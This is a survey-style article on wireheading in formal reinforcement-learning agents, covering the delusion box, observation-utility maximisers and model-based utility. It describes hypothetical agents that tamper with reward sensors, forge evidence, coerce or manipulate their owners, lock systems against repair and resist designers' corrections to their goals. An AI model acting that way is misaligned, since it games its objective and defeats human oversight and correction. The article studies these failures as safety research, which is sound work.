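# Observation-utility and value-learning agents as designs that avoid wireheading

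## Reward, utility and the wireheading problem

An agent wireheads when it gains reward by interfering with its reward signal or sensors instead of doing what its designers meant the reward to encourage. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. Since 2011, researchers have proposed agents that pursue something other than reward. An observation-utility maximiser uses a fixed utility function to score whole predicted courses of events. A value learner starts out uncertain about which utility function is correct and updates its beliefs as it gets evidence. Each design removes some reasons to tamper but leaves others, and identifying them requires a formal model of the agent.

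### Where the word comes from

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats and let them switch on the current by pressing a button. The rats soon pressed it compulsively and neglected food and sleep (recounted in Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*). Doctors who treated mental illness with electrodes later saw similar effects in people.

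The word also has a source in science fiction. In Larry Niven's Known Space stories, a "wirehead" is a person with an implant that stimulates the pleasure centre. The death of a wirehead is central to "Death by Ecstasy", which Niven first called "The Organleggers" and which the SF Encyclopedia's *Organlegging* entry dates to the January 1969 issue of the magazine *Galaxy*. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) traces the name directly to the rat experiments. The two accounts hardly conflict, since Niven's stories also refer to those experiments.

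### The agent, its history and its beliefs

The standard model is a cycle. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The interaction history before step $t$ is everything that has passed between them:

$$h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}.$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that takes a history and picks the next action. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that takes a history and an action and assigns a probability to each possible percept, written $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$. In the master's thesis *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) stresses that this definition assumes little. The next percept may depend on the whole past, and the agent never sees the underlying state directly.

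The agent does not know which environment it is in. It holds a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidates and gives each a weight $w_\nu$, its degree of belief that $\nu$ is the true one. Its overall prediction is the weighted average

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu\,\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t),$$

and after each percept it multiplies every weight by $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)/\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$. This is Bayes' rule. Candidates that predicted the percept well gain weight, and a candidate that gave it probability zero drops out for good.

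*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses the example of a chess-playing agent that receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For simplicity, we can ignore draws and treat each game as one step. Suppose the agent would win 90% of games against a weak opponent and 50% against a strong one, and it considers the two equally likely. Its predicted chance of winning is then $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. If it wins, the probability it assigns to the opponent being weak rises to $0.5 \times 0.9/0.7 \approx 0.64$, and its predicted chance of winning the next game rises to about 0.76.

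### The reward maximiser's rule

A reward maximiser chooses actions to maximise the sum of the rewards it expects to observe. For an agent that will run until step $m$, the value of a policy is

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}\left[\,\sum_{k=t}^{m} r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right],$$

where the expectation uses the agent's beliefs $\xi$ and the actions that $\pi$ would choose. (When the agent has no fixed end, a discount factor shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite.) To find the best policy the agent can, in principle, work backwards from the last step. It averages over the percepts that each final action might bring, keeps the action with the highest average, then does the same one step earlier with those results in hand. Written out in full, the rule is

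$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\left(\sum_{k=t}^{m} r_k\right)\prod_{k=t}^{m}\xi(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is this rule with every computable environment included in $\mathcal{M}$. Each environment has a starting weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $\nu$, so simpler environments start with more weight. Nobody can run AIXI exactly, because $K$ is incomputable, but some programs approximate it. AIXI serves as a model of an agent with unlimited computing power, but it still has known faults. Aslanides reviews proofs that it can stop exploring too early and that a badly chosen prior can keep it on a poor policy indefinitely.

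AIXI also strictly separates the agent from its environment, whereas a real agent is a physical part of the world it acts on. AIXI cannot represent damage to its own program. But a reward sensor can be part of the environment, so an AIXI-like agent can learn that some sequence of actions is followed by high readings forever.

### Winning the game or setting the sensor

A chess agent that understands its own hardware has a second option besides playing. It can fix its reward sensor so that the reading is always 1. Everitt and Hutter separate two quantities that ordinary reinforcement learning treats as one. The inner reward is what the judge of the game emits on seeing the board, and the observed reward is what reaches the agent. They call a change that the agent makes between the two a delusion. For a single decision their version of the reward maximiser's rule is to pick the action with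 the highest

$$V^{\mathrm{RL}}(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\left(\sum_{r} r\,B(r \mid s)\right).$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world after the action, including the state of the sensor, and $B$ stands for the agent's beliefs. The inner sum is the reward $r$ that the agent expects to observe in state $s$.

This example uses the earlier numbers and assumes that an agent busy with its sensor loses the game. The last column shows the value under a utility function that assigns 1 to a won board and −1 to a lost one.

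| Action | What happens on the board | Observed reward | Value to a reward maximiser | Value by the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play chess | Win 70%, loss 30% | Matches the board | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Set the sensor to maximum | Loss | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The reward maximiser sets the sensor. It still does so when the attempt lowers its reward at first, provided enough games remain. Suppose the agent has ten games left and must lose the first, for a reward of −1, while it works on the sensor. It then expects a total of $-1 + 9 = 8$, compared with $10 \times 0.4 = 4$ if it plays all ten without changing the sensor.

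The agent may tamper even if the attempt is not certain to succeed. In the single game, let $w$ be the chance of winning by playing and $p$ the chance that the tampering works. If the tampering fails, the agent loses and the sensor correctly reads −1. The expected reward is $2w - 1$ for playing and $2p - 1$ for tampering, so the agent tampers whenever $p$ is larger than $w$. Everitt and Hutter grant that the reward scheme works for a moderately intelligent agent. Such an agent doesn't know a workable way to reach the sensor, so its $p$ is close to zero. Better planning will raise $w$, but there is no reason to expect $p$ to stay the same.

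In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter prove a more general version of this point. If rewards range from 0 to 1, any history in which every reward is 1 is optimal for a reward maximiser, whatever corruption produced it. Ten real wins and ten false readings therefore give the chess agent the same total reward, and it tampers with its sensor only because that is the more reliable way to get it.

The agent is still dangerous once it has done this. The sum runs over all the remaining steps, so anyone who might repair the sensor is a threat to it. The same report describes a hypothetical automated system administrator that notices an almost perfect correlation between its reward and one variable in a computer's memory. It changes the variable, which raises its reward by many orders of magnitude, and then starts to encrypt the whole system with its own secret key so that nothing can bring the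 number down again.

Aslanides simulated this choice with a Bayesian reward maximiser that plans six steps ahead. The agent searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile modifies the agent so that every later percept carries maximal reward. The agent explores normally until the self-modification tile comes within its six-step horizon, then abandons the search and heads directly there. Afterwards it does nothing useful, since every action now yields the same reward. The demonstration confirms that an agent following the reward-maximising rule literally takes such a shortcut when it is within view. It is not evidence that agents find shortcuts unaided, because Aslanides put the tile there himself.

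### How a utility function differs from a reward

A reward is a number that arrives from outside, as data. A utility function $u$ is a rule that the agent holds and applies to the futures it predicts. In the single-decision setting the utility agent picks the action with the highest

$$V_u(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\,u(s).$$

No $r$ appears in this expression. The agent can foresee that the sensor would read 1, but this does not increase its expected utility because $u$ depends on the board. In the last column of the table, tampering therefore scores −1 whether or not it works. Everitt and Hutter compare the two agents to the two answers to Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a device that offers the most pleasant delusions but makes its user useless to the real world. The reward maximiser would enter the machine, while the utility agent would refuse.

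Not every utility function prevents wireheading. Aslanides gives the more general definition, in which utility is a function of the interaction history, and a reward maximiser is the special case $u(h_{1:k}) = r_k$. The protection therefore depends on the function's inputs. False readings add no utility when it is calculated from the board itself, but a good forgery yields full utility when it is calculated from camera images of the board. The "delusion box" thought experiment of 2011 demonstrates this weakness.

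Utility functions are also harder to create than rewards. Writing one down is easy for chess but very hard for a goal like making people happy. The function must also apply to the agent's internal model of the world, which its designers may be unable to read if it is stored in a neural network. Reward avoids both problems, since a person can press a button in proportion to how pleased they are. Value learners, which treat the correct utility function as something to learn, are meant to keep that convenience without making the button press the goal.

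### What it means to have an incentive

An agent has an incentive to do something when the best plan under its own objective includes doing it. Everitt and colleagues describe this causally, as the agent being able to bring about an event that raises its observed reward. An incentive in this sense does not require an urge or a feeling. A reward maximiser has no incentive to alter a reward program that already gives the maximum reward in every state, because it would gain nothing. False readings can also occur without any incentive, as when a sensor breaks by accident.

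Defining incentives by the best plan is attractive in practice because, if that plan contains no tampering, making the agent a better planner does not introduce any. This is why Everitt and colleagues describe their design principles as robust to arbitrary increases in capability. The drawback is that the results concern ideal agents, and Everitt and Hutter concede in the 2018 report that practical agents are rarely perfectly Bayesian. They expect agents to approach the ideal as they grow more intelligent, because any intelligent agent gains by doing so. How far the formal results apply to any real system depends on this argument, which is theoretical rather than empirical.

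### What an agent can tamper with

Tampering means changing the process that produces the reward, which is narrower than collecting reward in ways nobody intended. In the video game CoastRunners, designers wanted a trained agent to win a boat race, but it circled through the same few targets and crashed into other boats because that scored more points. The agent did not change the scoring, which was a poor description of the goal. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming and distinguish it from tampering. An agent can tamper with the process in four places.

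One way an agent can wirehead is reward-function tampering, which means changing its goal function, the program that computes reward or utility. For example, a machine that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update with a reward function that always returns the maximum. A chess agent could rewrite the routine that scores a finished game.

The agent can instead tamper with the input, leaving the function alone but falsifying the information that goes into it. Everitt and Hutter imagine a surveillance system that earns reward for low crime and short-circuits its cameras so that no crime appears. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no dirt can tamper with its input without damaging anything, by pointing its sensors at a clean part of the room. The chess agent's stuck sensor loosely fits this category, although Everitt and colleagues classify overwriting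 a reward program's output as tampering with the function.

An agent that learns its goal while acting can also tamper with the evidence about that goal. In another of the 2018 scenarios, a city hands its budget and utilities to an AI that learns what residents want from a web form. The AI discovers that it can fill in the form itself and approves all its own actions, including the action of approving them, so the residents' real preferences no longer influence what it learns. Similarly, a chess agent that had to learn which positions count as wins from a judge's verdicts could forge verdicts in favour of positions that are easy to reach.

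Finally, an agent can manipulate the people who supply the evidence. In the same report, a household robot gets its reward from a remote control that responds only to its owner's fingerprint and sends its signal over an encrypted channel. The robot leaves these protections intact, but takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one each time the reward falls below the maximum. Drugs, false memories and a doctored news feed would also work, and a leading question might. For example, a robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils might word a question to its supervisor to invite the answer "paper clips". Securing the channel doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation, because the person really did send the data.

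## 2011: agents that judge whole histories instead of summing reward

Two papers at the August 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence in Mountain View, California, considered agents that can alter their own inputs. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau compared four agents and argued that three of them would forge their observations, including two that receive no reward. Daniel Dewey proposed the observation-utility maximiser.

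### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, split the world outside the agent into two parts. The inner environment is where things really happen. Between it and the agent sits the delusion box, which stands for any means the agent has of changing its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that hands out its reward. Each action is a pair, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t\rangle$. The inner environment responds to $a^e_t$ with an observation $o^e_t$. The box then runs the program $d_t$ on that observation, and the agent receives the result:

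$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

The box initially copies its input, but a chess agent could send it a program that outputs a picture of a won board regardless of the actual position.

The four agents share one decision rule. Each chooses its actions to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k\ge t}\omega(t,k)\,u(h_{1:k})\right],$$

where $u$ is the utility of the history up to step $k$, and $\omega(t,k)$ is the weight that the agent at time $t$ puts on that step. They differ only in these two functions.

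| Agent | Utility at step $k$ | Weight on future steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward just observed, from 0 to 1 | Equal for a fixed number of steps |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations satisfy the goal (once at most), otherwise 0 | Halves with each step |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the observation correctly, otherwise 0 | Equal for a fixed number of steps |
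| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h_{1:k})$ | All on one step, a fixed distance ahead |

In the last row, $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the environments that could have produced the history $h$. It falls as the agent learns, because each informative observation rules out some environments.

### Which agents use the box

The reward-seeking agent programs the box to replace its reward with 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*. Ring and Orseau add a threshold. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, a generous figure that allows the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the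 latest when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For $\bar r = 0.5$, $P$ must exceed two thirds. If honest work gives the agent a reward of $\bar r$ whether or not there is a box, the condition weakens to $P > \bar r$, the same comparison the chess agent made between its chances of tampering and of winning. The algebra is correct, but Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make $P$ as high as necessary. A reward maximiser that stops exploring early might never find the box.

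The goal-seeking agent has no reward to forge, but it judges success by its observations. Suppose it needs $n$ steps to forge observations that satisfy the goal and $l$ steps to reach the goal in the inner environment. Forging has a value of at least $P\cdot 2^{-n}$ and honest work a value of at most $2^{-l}$, so the agent uses the box if $P > 2^{\,n-l}$. If forging takes 2 steps and the honest route takes 10, the agent forges at any probability $P$ above 1/256. The threshold is this low because utility halves with each step. If utility shrank by 1% per step instead, the threshold would be about 0.92. If the honest route were as short as the forgery, the argument would give no reason to forge.

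A prediction-seeking agent would use the delusion box to avoid errors it would otherwise make while learning its environment. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining weight, so an agent makes roughly $-\log_2\rho$ errors before it settles on a hypothesis with prior weight $\rho$. Suppose that all environments with a delusion box have a combined weight of $2^{-10}$, while the true environment alone has $2^{-1000}$. The agent will learn that it has a box after about 10 errors, but learning the rest of its world could take 1,000. It therefore programs the box to output something predictable. This argument requires an inner environment that the agent can't yet fully predict, so an agent that watches only a clock it already understands has no reason to fake its observations.

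Forging observations doesn't help the knowledge-seeking agent. If it sets the box to output a row of zeros, every candidate environment with a box predicts those zeros, so the observation eliminates none of them. The agent can't push $\rho(h)$ below the combined weight of those environments unless it looks at the inner environment.

Ring and Orseau claim only that this agent "will not consistently use" the box. The qualification is necessary because the agent can learn from trying the box once, which rules out environments without one, and because a program that only reverses the order of the pixels hides nothing. Their argument covers only an optimal agent that already knows the true environment when it plans. They expect the learning version to behave similarly, but they don't prove it, and they don't mention the difference in their conclusion.

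They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their argument supports only the narrower claim that this agent has no lasting use for forged observations. No one has given the agent a task. Their model also assumes that every environment is a deterministic program, so each unpredictable digit in a random stream eliminates candidate programs, and the agent values the stream as much as a scientific discovery.

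### What a deluded agent still cares about

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the reward-seeking agent can either stay as it is, with the box supplying a reward of 1, or become a "simpleton" that repeats one action and makes the box output 0. The reward is then 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. The agent can still watch for threats, because it uses the box to forge only the reward and lets other information through.

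The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, which blinds them to anything that might destroy them. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal seeker might first find a safe state, perhaps by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and only then switch on the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, but keeping its code intact doesn't by itself give it anything new to learn. The exact equivalence with a survival agent holds for the two-program case, and Ring and Orseau think it is reasonable to expect the same of real agents.

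### Dewey's case against reward

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, starts from I. J. Good's theory that an ultraintelligent machine would improve itself repeatedly. How well the world then fulfilled human values would depend on the machine's goals. Dewey argues that in the real world reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which doesn't match any human goal. If designers reward a machine for curing patients, it will treat cures as a means of getting reward and abandon them when it finds a more reliable one, as the chess agent abandoned its game to set its sensor. A more careful reward scheme makes the intended behaviour yield more reward, but the machine's goal is still to maximise reward.

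### The observation-utility maximiser

Dewey's alternative has a utility function $U$ that takes a complete interaction history and returns one number. In the decision rule, $U$ takes the place of the sum of rewards:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\sum_{h_{1:m}} U(h_{1:m})\,P(h_{1:m}\mid h_{<t}\,a).$$

The sum runs over every complete history that begins with the past $h_{<t}$ and the action $a$. The agent assigns each history a probability $P$, which covers both its own later actions and what it will observe.

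Since $U$ applies to the whole history, the value of a late observation can depend on an early action. For example, a picture of a won board can count for less if the agent interfered with the camera three games earlier. The rule doesn't require this, however, since the sum of recorded rewards is also a possible $U$.

Dewey claims that a well-designed agent of this kind will not rewrite $U$, falsify its memories or corrupt its sensors. The chess agent can serve as a test of each claim. As before, it has a 70% chance of winning a game, and $U$ assigns 1 to a win and −1 to a loss.

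### Rewriting the utility function

Suppose the agent could replace $U$ with a function $U'$ that always returns 1. It would then have no reason to play and would lose. The agent chooses using $U$, which gives that future −1, compared with 0.4 for playing. The same future scores 1 under $U'$, but the agent doesn't use $U'$ to decide. This is current-utility evaluation, in which the agent judges every future by the function it holds now, including futures in which its goal has changed.

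The result depends on how the agent predicts its own behaviour. Everitt and Hutter distinguish two kinds of agent. The first expects to keep following its current policy even if its utility function changes, while the second expects such a change to alter its actions. For example, an upgrade might raise the chance of winning from 70% to 75% but corrupt $U$ as a side effect. The first agent ignores the corruption, values the upgrade at 0.5 and accepts it. The second expects the corruption to make it stop playing and lose, so it values the upgrade at −1 and declines.

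Neither agent rewrites $U$ to get an easy score, but only the second protects $U$ from changes. An exception is a $U$ that assigns value to being changed. Dewey's rule describes the second agent when $P$ correctly predicts the agent's later actions. Formal proofs about self-rewriting followed in later years.

This protection also works against the designers. If they wrote $U$ so that a stalemate counts as a win, the agent will expect their correction to lower its utility and will have a reason to prevent it. Everitt and Hutter note that the agent that ignores corruption of its goals is indifferent to such corrections.

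### Falsifying memories

The agent acts on a stored record of its history, which it may be able to edit. Suppose $U$ counts wins minus losses over a ten-game match, and the agent has won two of the first five games and lost three. It could write five wins into its memory, but the complete history it predicts would still contain two wins and three losses, followed by the falsification, so those games would still contribute −1 to its score. The edit might also lower its score in the remaining games, because an agent that remembers five easy wins will overestimate its chances against this opponent and may choose worse moves. If the false record had no effect on later play, the agent would be indifferent to it.

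This claim also follows from judging by the present $U$, as long as the program scores histories of what actually happens. An engineer could accidentally break this protection by having the program predict what its memory file will contain at the end of the match and apply $U$ to those contents. Editing the file would then raise the score.

### Corrupting the sensors

Forged observations are harder to handle because they enter the history before the agent applies $U$. A camera image is part of what the agent observed even if the agent pasted a photograph over the lens. Everitt and Hutter found the same problem in agents that judge simulated futures by their current reward function. These agents have no incentive to corrupt the reward signal or the reward function, but they can still gain by corrupting observations.

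Dewey's claim about sensors therefore holds only if $U$ correctly discounts observations from damaged sensors. The table compares three ways of writing $U$ for a chess agent that watches the board through a camera, assuming that the agent stops playing and loses if it covers the lens with a picture of a won board.

| How $U$ treats the picture | Play with a 70% chance | Play with a 30% chance | Cover the lens |
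|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it at face value | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1 |
| Scores any history with a covered lens as 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Estimates the real result from the whole history | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1 |

With the first utility function, the agent covers the lens in both games. This is the same problem as the delusion box, even though the agent receives no reward signal and has not changed its utility function.

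Giving uncertain results a neutral score of 0 deters the agent from covering the lens only when it expects to score above 0 by playing. Against the stronger opponent, it covers the lens because it would probably lose, and an uncertain result scores better than a loss. A harsher penalty would stop this, but a rule that punished every interference with the camera would also discourage the agent from cleaning a dirty lens.

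The third function gives the right behaviour in both games. It can be written as

$$U(h) = \sum_{s} P(s\mid h)\,u(s),$$

where $s$ is the actual result on the board and $u(s)$ its value. The history $h$ includes the act of covering the lens, so the picture is no longer evidence of a win. This agent even has a reason to maintain its camera, since it plays worse when it can't see the board. But someone has to supply the probabilities $P(s\mid h)$, and they have to be right for every trick that the agent might discover.

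In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard traces the self-delusion in Ring and Orseau's paper to utility functions that depend only on observations. A utility function that ignores actions can't account for the agent having forged its observations. This explains the reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents well, but it is less convincing for the prediction-seeking agent, whose predictions do use the record of its actions. That agent forges its observations because its record of the forgery makes them easier to predict. Including actions in $U$ therefore makes it possible to discount forged observations correctly, but doesn't guarantee it.

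*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, an early paper that cites Dewey, says this kind of design has a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs. But Dewey's $U$ applies to histories, and the sensor problem comes from the difference between the two. The post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* raises this problem for utility functions over whole histories. $U$ can penalize actions that look like tampering, but its instructions would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit any flaw in them. For example, if $U$ discounts pictures taken through a covered lens but not pictures of a second board that the agent has set up in a won position, the agent sets up the second board. It also protects this faulty $U$ from repair, for the reasons that support Dewey's first claim. The post proposes defining utility over the program that generates the world instead.

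In Dewey's design, the difficulty is writing $U$ rather than guarding a reward channel. His paper mainly proposes an agent that learns its utility function from evidence.

### Early objections

Some readers doubted that even the claim about rewriting $U$ would hold for a physical machine. In *Learning What to Value* (Tyler, 2011), a Usenet thread about a draft of Dewey's paper, Curt Welch argued that any real version of the agent must contain hardware that calculates expected value. One part of the machine would then calculate a value and another would pick actions to maximise that output, so he thought Dewey's argument against reward maximisers applied to it as well. Tim Tyler partly agreed. He thought such machines were likely to wirehead unless their designers took special care, but he saw some advantage in building the goal into the agent instead of making it work out the goal from a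 reward signal.

Welch's objection conflates two kinds of machine. One chooses the action that it predicts will make its calculator show a high number, so it has a reason to tamper with the calculator. The other, Dewey's agent, uses the calculator to score a predicted history. If that history includes tampering and a lost game, a calculator that still contains $U$ gives it a low score now, even though the damaged calculator would show a high number later. Calling the score a "reward" doesn't change this, because the score doesn't come from the environment.

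The objection has more force against machines that don't predict histories. Welch expected practical AI to learn which choices had worked in similar situations, without simulating the future at every move. Tyler expected machines to predict their future inputs, more or less as Dewey's formula requires. Everitt and Hutter's later work supports Welch on this narrower point. They saw no way for an agent without an explicit model of its environment to separate the simulated future from its evaluation, and they left open the question of how to build one that could.

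Yampolskiy (2013) concluded in the survey *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that wireheading remained unsolved for self-improving optimisers above a certain capacity. Whether Dewey's agent wireheads depends partly on how the term is defined. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the delusion box the natural way to extend the term to agents without a reward signal. By that standard, an observation-utility maximiser wireheads if it treats its camera input as accurate, even though it never alters $U$.

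## 2011–2016: utility over a learned world model, and agents that can rewrite themselves

Dewey's agent resists forged observations only if its utility function can estimate what really happened, and someone has to supply the probabilities for that estimate. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed that the agent learn these probabilities. It first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then calculates utility from that model's variables.

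Hibbard took the idea from the way he thinks about his dogs. While he was writing, they were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen because he couldn't hear them. He cares about how the dogs really are, and he judges this by a mental model built from what he has seen and heard. Films on television show him false images but don't change his beliefs about the dogs, because he knows films are make-believe.

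### Computing utility from a learned model

In Hibbard's design, a model $q$ is a program, possibly with some randomness, that takes the agent's actions and produces observations. The agent adopts the program that best explains its history, with a preference for short programs:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} P(h\mid q)\,2^{-|q|}.$$

Here $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that the program would produce the observations in $h$ in response to the agent's actions, and $|q|$ is the program's length. The program also has internal variables that the agent may never observe. Let $z$ be one possible sequence of their values. Several sequences usually fit the same history, so the agent averages over them:

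$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

This works like the utility function that estimated a chess game's result from the whole history, except that a learned model now supplies the probabilities.

Designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to the model's variables by name. They describe what they value in a specification, such as text or a set of images, and the agent later looks for something in its model that matches. During training, the agent follows a temporary utility function that rewards learning the model, then switches to the one its designers intended.

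### A guessing game with a delusion box

One of Hibbard's two examples is a world with three variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each either true or false. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but not $r$. At each step it makes a guess, and its utility is 1 if the guess equals $r$ and 0 otherwise. Its designers specify the target only as the environment variable that the agent does not observe. The variables change according to

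$$s_t = r_{t-1}\oplus v_{t-1},\qquad r_t = s_{t-1},\qquad v_t = r_{t-1},$$

where $\oplus$ gives true when exactly one of its inputs is true. With a probability of 1% at each step, $s$ takes the opposite value instead. The agent also has a delusion box: it can replace both of its readings with any values it likes.

Hibbard argues that the agent will very probably learn these rules if its training is long enough. Apart from occasional reversals, the two visible variables usually repeat a seven-step pattern. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they can't encode a position in that pattern on their own. When the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the pattern usually resumes where it would have been if the box had stayed off, so the position must be stored somewhere other than in the readings. Hibbard also wrote a short program to test 1,458 combinations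 of simple rules and starting values, and only the rules above reproduced the pattern.

Once the agent has learned the rules, it can guess correctly every time with the box off, because $r$ copies the previous value of $s$, which the agent has just seen. (Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, puts its accuracy at 99%, but his rules allow 100%.) With the box on, it has to predict $s$ without seeing it, and the 1% reversals accumulate. By the rules above, its guesses are right about 96% of the time after seven steps with the box on and about 72% after 70 steps, and eventually they are no better than chance. The forged readings don't make up for this loss because the utility function compares the guess with $r$, so the agent leaves the box off.

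This incentive to keep watching comes from the randomness. In a deterministic world, an agent with a correct model would neither gain nor lose by blinding itself. Hibbard acknowledges this, and that he offers examples instead of a proof for a broad class of agents. His example makes observation unusually valuable, since the agent's only goal is to guess well and watching takes no effort. An agent with a different goal might accept some blindness if maintaining its sensors took effort away from its task.

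### Why delusion drops out of the formula

In an appendix to their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter give a shorter, more general version of the argument. They divide the state of the world into two parts. The delusion $d$ is whatever the agent has done to its sensor, and the inner state $\check{s}$ is everything else, including the chess board. They call a utility function inner-state-based if it depends only on $\check{s}$. The value of an action is then

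$$V_u(a) = \sum_{\check{s}} u(\check{s}) \sum_{d} B(\check{s},d\mid a) = \sum_{\check{s}} u(\check{s})\,B(\check{s}\mid a).$$

The last step sums the probabilities of all the delusions that could accompany the same inner state. Two actions that give the chess agent the same chance of winning on the board therefore have the same value, whatever they do to the sensor.

The theorem shows that the agent gains nothing from a delusion, but the agent also has no reason to protect its sensor, because the theorem covers a single decision, after which the agent has no further use for information. Hibbard's agent keeps acting, so it needs to observe its environment and has a reason to avoid the box.

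A utility function over states does not guarantee this protection, because the state includes the sensor. Everitt and Hutter construct the function $u(\check{s},d) = d(u'(\check{s}))$, where $u'$ is the correct score and $d$ is what the sensor does to it. A sensor stuck at 1 gives full utility on any board, so an agent with this function behaves like a reward maximiser. They also consider functions that depend only slightly on the sensor. If tampering can change the utility of any state by at most $\epsilon$, the agent will give up at most $\epsilon$ of real value for a delusion.

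In a footnote, Everitt and Hutter report that Hibbard told them privately that his functions are "different in spirit" from theirs. They don't give his reasons, but reply that a similar argument seems to apply to both. One important difference is that Everitt and Hutter start with a state already divided into the sensor and everything else, whereas Hibbard's agent has to discover the division. In the guessing game, it learns by experiment that the box changes its readings but doesn't change the underlying pattern. The appendix proves that delusion is useless once the utility function respects this division, but not that an agent will learn the division.

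### Finding the valued things inside the model

The main objection to these designs is that someone has to locate the things people value inside a model that the agent built for itself. Hibbard says that designers who know the environment completely, as with chess, can write the utility function directly in terms of the model, while designers who know nothing about it can't write a specification. He places the physical world between these extremes. For example, designers might assign a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 when he isn't, and the agent would have to recognise both John Smith and his health in its model. Hibbard assumes that recognition algorithms can do this and doesn't discuss how.

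In the guessing game, the specification works because the model contains exactly one unobserved variable. If the model had two such variables or none, the agent would have no clear goal. Hibbard says the agent might then fail, or might keep exploring until it finds a match. A wrong match could do more harm than no match, because the agent would pursue it. For example, a chess agent might match "the board" to the part of its model that tracks the camera image. Covering the lens would then count as a win, so the agent would have the same incentive to forge observations as before.

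Designers may also be unable to check the match because, as Everitt and Hutter warn, they may not be able to read the agent's model. In later work that strengthens this objection, Hibbard predicts that advanced AI systems will learn world models more complex than any human mental model, such as a map of the relationships among billions of people. He gives this as one reason people won't be able to build detailed safeguards into such systems. It would be just as hard for them to confirm that the agent has matched "John Smith" to the right person.

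Hibbard replies that people seem to manage the same task, since they learn about the world and attach their motives to things they have learned about, such as their mothers. He adds that the alternatives also require knowledge of the environment. A utility function over observations works only if someone knows which observations indicate success, and a reward signal works only if its source already knows what the agent should do. This is fair, but it shows only that other designs share the difficulty. In his 2015 book he also considers errors in the model itself. These would lead to errors in utility, but an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer is in danger whatever its goal.

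Another reply is to let the agent learn the utility function too. In Everitt and Hutter's version, designers supply a set of candidate functions and the agent uses evidence to choose among them. Hibbard also came to favour learning. He compares human values to language, where translation programs that learn from examples do better than those that follow rules written by linguists. But he sees a circularity, because it takes a powerful AI to learn human values accurately, and a powerful AI isn't safe until it has learned them. To avoid this, he proposes using one agent to build a model without being able to act on the world, and then a second agent that uses the model to act. Learning makes the matching problem easier for designers, but the agent's goal then depends on evidence that it may be able to influence.

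### An agent that can replace its own policy

A utility function that is unaffected by false readings doesn't prevent wireheading if the agent is willing to replace that function. Dewey argued informally that his agent would not replace it, and Hibbard proved a version of the claim. At each step, the policy of Hibbard's agent returns an action and the policy the agent will follow from then on. The agent uses its present utility function to choose the best such pair, and it keeps its current policy unless an alternative is better.

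Hibbard shows that this agent never changes its policy. Suppose that switching to another policy after some action had strictly higher expected utility. Then switching would also have higher expected utility after at least one of the observations that could follow. After that observation, the new policy would choose a better pair of action and successor than the current policy would, which is impossible because the current policy always chooses the best pair. The proof assumes that the agent discounts future utility at a constant rate and that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program.

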